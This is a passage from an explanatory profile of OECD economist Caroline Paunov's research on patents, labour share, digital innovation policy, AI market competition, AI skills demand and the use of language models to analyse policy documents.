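The last two effects remove national and industry-wide changes, much as in the internet study. With all the controls included, β, the gap in elasticity between the most and least patent-intensive industries, is −0.064. If patenting doubles, the labour share in the most patent-intensive industries falls by about 4.3% relative to the least intensive, for example from 60% to 57.4%. A note in the February draft gives 6.4% because it multiplies the elasticity by the percentage change, which is accurate only for small changes.

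The regression covers patents of all kinds, so it cannot isolate digital innovation. It also only compares industries with one another, so it cannot show that a country's overall labour share falls. The measure of patent intensity comes from the World Bank surveys that Paunov and Rollo used for their study of the internet. Using it means assuming that the industries with the most patent holders in developing countries are also the ones that rely most on patents in rich countries.

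### Removing rents beforehand

Paunov and Guellec accepted that taxes were necessary but gave three reasons why governments should also prevent excessive rents from arising. Progressive income taxes already existed everywhere and had not reduced inequality enough. Companies could move intangible assets, such as patents, to low-tax countries. And a tax office could not easily tell a reward for innovation from a profit due to weak competition, so taxing both heavily might discourage innovation.

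They proposed narrower or shorter patents and other intellectual property rights for digital innovations, because economies of scale and network effects already protect the innovator. They also wanted governments to encourage markets where firms could buy licences to use protected inventions. They asked governments to review, while respecting privacy, the rules that gave platforms exclusive control of the personal data their users produced. They wrote that competition authorities urgently needed a general approach to platforms, and cited the French and German authorities' concern that a dominant firm could buy a promising competitor whose sales were too small to trigger a merger review.

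Support for innovation would also have to change. Tax credits for R&D mainly help established companies, because many start-ups have no profits to tax. Paunov and Guellec cited the French credit as a better design because it pays loss-making firms in cash. They also recommended making it easier for small firms to win public contracts.

Their evidence supports the diagnosis more directly than it supports these proposals. None of the regressions tests whether shorter patents or wider access to data would reduce top incomes, or by how much. Stronger competition could also increase firms' risk of being displaced, and by their own argument investors would then ask for a higher risk premium.

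Guellec and Paunov had softened some of the wording by November. In February they wrote that older innovation policies "need reviewing", and in the November working paper that these policies "may be reviewed". Guellec left the policy section out of the 2021 chapter, along with the passages of the introduction that explained the drawbacks of taxation and listed the alternatives. Guellec also dropped the last two sentences of the working paper's abstract, where the two had warned that rents become harmful beyond a certain level and suggested that governments reduce the conditions that favour them. The chapter still names competition policy and intellectual property among the things that determine how concentrated a digital market becomes.

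## What has she advised governments to do about digital technology and AI?

Paunov mainly advises governments to make access to data part of innovation policy, adapt their support programmes faster, and help weaker firms and regions use new technology. She and Guellec set this out in the OECD's *Innovation policies in the digital age* (2018), which came out of TIP's project on digital and open innovation. Her later papers cover particular industries, cities and AI. Her work on AI deals with its economics, including who has the skills to work with it, how it spreads among firms, whether its markets stay open to competitors, and who gains. She does not appear to have commented publicly on AI safety in the sense of advanced systems escaping human control.

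### How digital technology changes innovation

Besides making copies almost free, digital technology makes it cheaper to find customers and research partners, check whether they are reliable, and communicate with them. For example, Data61, an Australian public research centre, built a searchable database of more than 45,000 experts that companies can use to find researchers in related fields.

Guellec and Paunov trace several changes in innovation to these lower costs. Data become an essential input. Uber, for instance, could not run its service without knowing the current supply of cars and demand for rides. Firms can release unfinished products and correct them after seeing how customers react. Carmakers launch new models about once a year, but Tesla updates its cars' software much more often. Most such updates are small, so more frequent updates do not necessarily mean faster technical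 progress. Companies also collaborate more, because few have all the skills they need. Manufacturers increasingly sell services with their goods. Siemens, for example, installs sensors in its appliances to maintain them better.

A small firm can in principle download the same public data as a large one, but it needs analysts, software and good management to make money from it. When everyone has access to the same data, the most capable users can apply their advantage across a much larger market. Paunov and Rollo's earlier study of the internet suggested something similar.

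### What governments should change

The advice on data differs most from older innovation policy. Guellec and Paunov want the widest possible access, but with different rules for different kinds of data. The case for openness is strongest for data from public services and publicly funded research. The creators of TransportAPI, for example, used data from Britain's public portal to build a journey planner covering all modes of transport.

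Opening up private data is harder, because a manufacturer that had to publish data on how its machines perform might reveal secrets to competitors. A company better at analysing data might also come between the manufacturer and its customers. Guellec and Paunov compare this to what happened to the press, which lost much of its advertising income when internet platforms became the usual route to readers. They would prefer governments to create the conditions for a market in data, though they expect it to develop slowly because data collected for one purpose may be worth little for another, and buyers find data quality hard to judge. They report proposals that people should own, and perhaps sell, the personal data they generate, but do not endorse them.

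Policy also has to move faster, because a ministry that takes years to design a grant may end up supporting an obsolete technology. Guellec and Paunov suggest testing several versions of a programme on a small scale, monitoring them closely, and then expanding or dropping them, although firms may hesitate to plan around a programme that could soon disappear. A government can also set a goal and let researchers choose the technology, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. Or it can use tax relief, which favours no technology but also rewards firms for work they would have done anyway. Guellec and Paunov also describe regulations that specify the harm to prevent and let companies decide how to prevent it.

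For public research, they recommend open access to publications and data, training in digital tools, and shared computing facilities. Japan spends more than $120 million a year on high-performance computing for its universities and public research centres. They also want governments to support new services, which R&D tax credits often miss because a new business model may require hardly any R&D.

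The two authors are more cautious about competition and patents in 2018 than in 2017, when they proposed narrower or shorter patents for digital innovations. They now ask governments to review competition policy, including the rules on takeovers, and suggest that concentration is a problem mainly when it holds back innovation. They also leave open some questions about AI and patents. If an AI system makes an invention, the owner could be the programmer, the user or whoever supplied the data. To be patented, an invention must also not be obvious to a skilled person. If the law counted an AI system as such a person, far fewer inventions might qualify in fields such as chemistry, where researchers already use AI heavily.

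Government delegates commented on the 2018 paper and CSTP approved it, which may explain some of this caution. The two papers also had different purposes, since the 2017 paper was about incomes and the 2018 paper was about innovation.

The recommendations rest mostly on economic reasoning and examples of national programmes, and Guellec and Paunov conclude that governments need more experiments to find out what works.

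### Farms, cars, shops and cities

A single set of policies is unlikely to suit every industry. In *How are digital technologies changing innovation?* (2019), Paunov and Planes-Satorra found that agriculture, carmaking and retail differ in what digital technology can improve, what data they need, and how easily firms can adopt the technology. A farmer can combine soil, weather and location data to decide when to spray or harvest. A retailer depends more on records of what customers buy, and a carmaker has to combine software with mechanical engineering. Opening up public weather records would therefore help farmers more than retailers.

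Paunov and Planes-Satorra recommended that governments take different approaches to data access and technology adoption in different industries. They also questioned governments' focus on R&D intensity (R&D spending as a share of the economy). A retailer that reorganises its deliveries with new software, for example, may raise productivity without raising R&D intensity.

In slides for a talk in Seville, Paunov (2018) argued that distance was not "dead" and that the world was "spiky", with innovation still concentrated in some places despite cheap communication. Paunov, Guellec and colleagues (2019), in *On the concentration of innovation in top cities in the digital age*, tested this with patent applications from 30 OECD countries. Between 2010 and 2014, 10% of cities accounted for 64% of applications to the European Patent Office. Tokyo, Seoul, San Francisco, Higashiosaka and Paris together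 accounted for 21.8%.

Big cities would have a large share of patents anyway because more people live there, so the change in their share over time is better evidence. Paunov and colleagues found that the top cities' share rose only modestly from 1995 to 2014, though it rose more in the United States than in Japan or Europe. They also found that patents for digital technology were more concentrated than other patents, and their regressions linked digital technology to more patenting, particularly in top cities. Digital technology therefore seems to have reinforced an existing concentration. Patents are an incomplete measure, however, because according to Guellec and Paunov much digital innovation consists of services that firms cannot patent.

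Because of this concentration, programmes that fund the best applicants wherever they are tend to give most of their money to places that are already ahead. Guellec and Paunov want governments to supplement these programmes with others that build on each region's strengths, as the European Union's "smart specialisation" policy does. They accept that this might reduce efficiency in the short term, but expect a wider range of places and talents to produce more discoveries later.

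### From digital policy to AI

In 2018, Guellec and Paunov left open whether AI differed fundamentally from earlier digital technology. They thought all the policy problems they had identified applied to AI, most of them more strongly.

One problem was governments' own lack of expertise. Businesses made most of the world's investment in AI, about $40 billion in 2016, and paid salaries that ministries and universities could not match. Guellec and Paunov asked who would fund basic research that also helped a company's competitors, and how governments could enforce principles such as accountability if they could not hire people who understood the technology. Her policy writing comes closest here to the concerns of AI safety researchers, who also worry about whether regulators can judge the systems they oversee.

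In a 2022 book chapter, Paunov and Guellec described AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, and as a research tool that could speed up work in other sciences. They compared 12 policy initiatives. Four were the AI strategies of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The other eight were programmes such as the Dutch "field labs", where firms and researchers test new technology together.

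The strategies concentrated on research and on training or attracting specialists, and did less to help ordinary businesses adopt AI. Their plans for ethical standards, data sharing and inclusion were often vague. Three of the eight programmes had not yet evaluated their impact. The Dutch labs counted projects, students, jobs and new companies, but these counts do not show what would have happened without the labs.

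Paunov and Guellec also noted that most national plans ranged from a few million to a few billion dollars over several years, while the five largest information technology companies spent more than $80 billion on R&D in 2019 alone. Not all of that went to AI, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion that business was the dominant force. None of the 12 cases came from the United States or China, where companies now develop most of the leading models, so the cases are a better guide for countries trying to keep up than for those two.

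### Are AI markets open to competitors?

Guellec and Paunov suggested in 2018 that digital markets might polarise between a few giants and many small, fast-changing firms. Recent figures on language models are partly consistent with this. According to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and each usually kept that position for only a few months.

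A count of developers doesn't measure how they divide the market. The Herfindahl index would be about 0.02 if 47 firms had equal sales, but about 0.64 if one had 80% and the other 46 shared the rest. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but acknowledges that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

Falling prices do not settle the matter either, because developers may keep wide profit margins if their costs fall as fast as their prices. Customers may also end up paying more, because developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and AI agents that carry out long tasks use far more tokens than a simple chatbot.

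Concentration is clearer among the suppliers of computing power. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for the graphics chips that run most AI models. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the think tank cep, Küsters and Kullas (2026) also identify computing power as the most serious bottleneck, even though developers now use open-source models much more.

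The 2018 analysis fits this part of the industry less well. Guellec and Paunov thought entry was becoming cheaper because a software company needs little equipment, but a company that trains a leading AI model needs enormous data centres, owned or rented. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025. Each answer from a model also uses chips and electricity, so serving another customer costs more than copying an ordinary program. Their argument about cheap entry applies better to firms that build products on existing models.

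An OECD brief recommends easier access to data, computing power and skills, and closer scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships that could shut out competitors. Guellec and Paunov gave similar advice in 2018. But the brief lists three other economists as its contacts, so it is not evidence of what Paunov now thinks.

### Who is hiring people with AI skills?

Eslava, Manca and Paunov, in *AI skills and capabilities in Canada* (2025), used more than 12 million online job postings from 2018 to 2023 to measure demand for people who develop or work with AI systems. Demand grew steadily until the last quarter of 2021, then slowed, but employers increasingly wanted specialists in areas such as machine learning and language processing.

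The OECD's summary of the results, *AI labour market demand* (2025), reports that these jobs made up less than 1% of all postings and that eight of 102 industries accounted for nearly 70% of the AI postings. Data scientists were the largest group, with 20% of AI postings, but only about a third of advertisements for data scientists mentioned AI skills. The OECD gives several possible reasons for the slowdown, including economic uncertainty and a shift towards retraining existing staff.

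Job postings cover only the skills that employers look for outside the firm. A bank that teaches its own analysts to use AI needs more AI skills but does not advertise for them, so a fall in postings need not mean that firms are losing interest in AI.

The series also ends just as generative AI was starting to spread through workplaces, and AI hiring has since picked up strongly. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the share of Canadian postings that require AI skills at 1.6% in 2024 and 3.5% in 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that the share of Canadian postings that mention AI nearly doubled in 2025, to 6%. The two sources' levels are not comparable, because a posting can mention AI without requiring any skill in it.

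The slowdown of 2022 and 2023 was therefore a poor guide to what followed, although the OECD did expect long-term growth. The study's policy advice, which holds up better, includes more flexible routes through higher education, closer co-operation between employers and colleges, and training designed for particular industries. The OECD also asked for timely data on the demand for skills. The study itself illustrates this need, since its newest figures were more than a year old when it came out in February 2025.

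### Using language software to compare policies

In 2018, Guellec and Paunov suggested that governments use software to search large collections of policy documents, patents and scientific articles for trends. Einhoff and Paunov did this in *Innovation policy transformed?* (2025), using topic modelling to analyse the science, technology and innovation strategies of 24 OECD countries. Topic modelling looks for groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "emissions", "hydrogen" and "climate". Researchers then decide what each group is about, and the software estimates how much of the text belongs to it.

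Societal goals made up more than 40% of the strategies' topics, over twice the share of traditional goals such as growth and competitiveness. The table lists the largest of these goals and the new policy approaches the authors identified.

| Topic | Share of strategies' topics |
|---|---|
| Green transition | 18.6% |
| Social and regional inclusion | 9.9% |
| Digitalisation | 9.5% |
| Joint governance | 5.4% |
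| Policy agility, including foresight and evaluation | 5.2% |
| Directional policy (steering innovation towards chosen goals) | 2.3% |

These percentages measure attention in official texts, and a government can write at length about a goal on which it spends little. The result also depends on the researchers' choices, such as how many topics to look for and what to call them. For instance, counting digitalisation as a societal goal greatly changes the total, since many governments pursue it for growth. Researchers usually check such results by comparing the software's classification with that of human readers and by repeating the analysis with a different number of topics.

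In *Cross-country skills-technology policy debates through large language models*, Einhoff, López Trejos and Paunov (2025) used language models to compare policy texts on skills and technology from Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Scientific, technical and digital skills dominated the debates, while green skills received relatively little attention. Soft skills, such as teamwork, came up in every field of technology. The most common policy instruments included direct funding and platforms for collaboration.

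Einhoff and colleagues conclude that language models can help analysts find patterns and gaps in large numbers of texts, but that experts must oversee the work and interpret the results carefully. In the case of green skills, a model may correctly find that a set of documents hardly mentions them, but an expert has to work out whether the government has neglected the subject or covered it elsewhere, perhaps in a climate plan. Language models can also misinterpret a passage or describe a programme that does not exist, and these errors can be found only by checking the original documents.

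### Spreading the benefits

The attention to inclusion in national strategies matches chapter 3 of the OECD's *Science, Technology and Innovation Outlook 2025*, where Paunov, Planes-Satorra and Mackle distinguish between benefiting from innovation and taking part in it. For example, a cheap translation program helps people who need to read foreign documents but may reduce demand for translators, and it can be designed without input from either group.

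The chapter's advice to keep backing the leaders while helping weaker regions is much the same as Guellec and Paunov's 2018 position on cities. Tight budgets now make it harder to pay for separate excellence and inclusion programmes. In the foreword to the Outlook, the OECD recommends looking for measures that serve several goals at once, with more co-operation between ministries and more joint funding with business.

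TIP's current project on frontier technology also covers the creation and spread of new technology, but Paunov does not appear to have published any findings from it yet.
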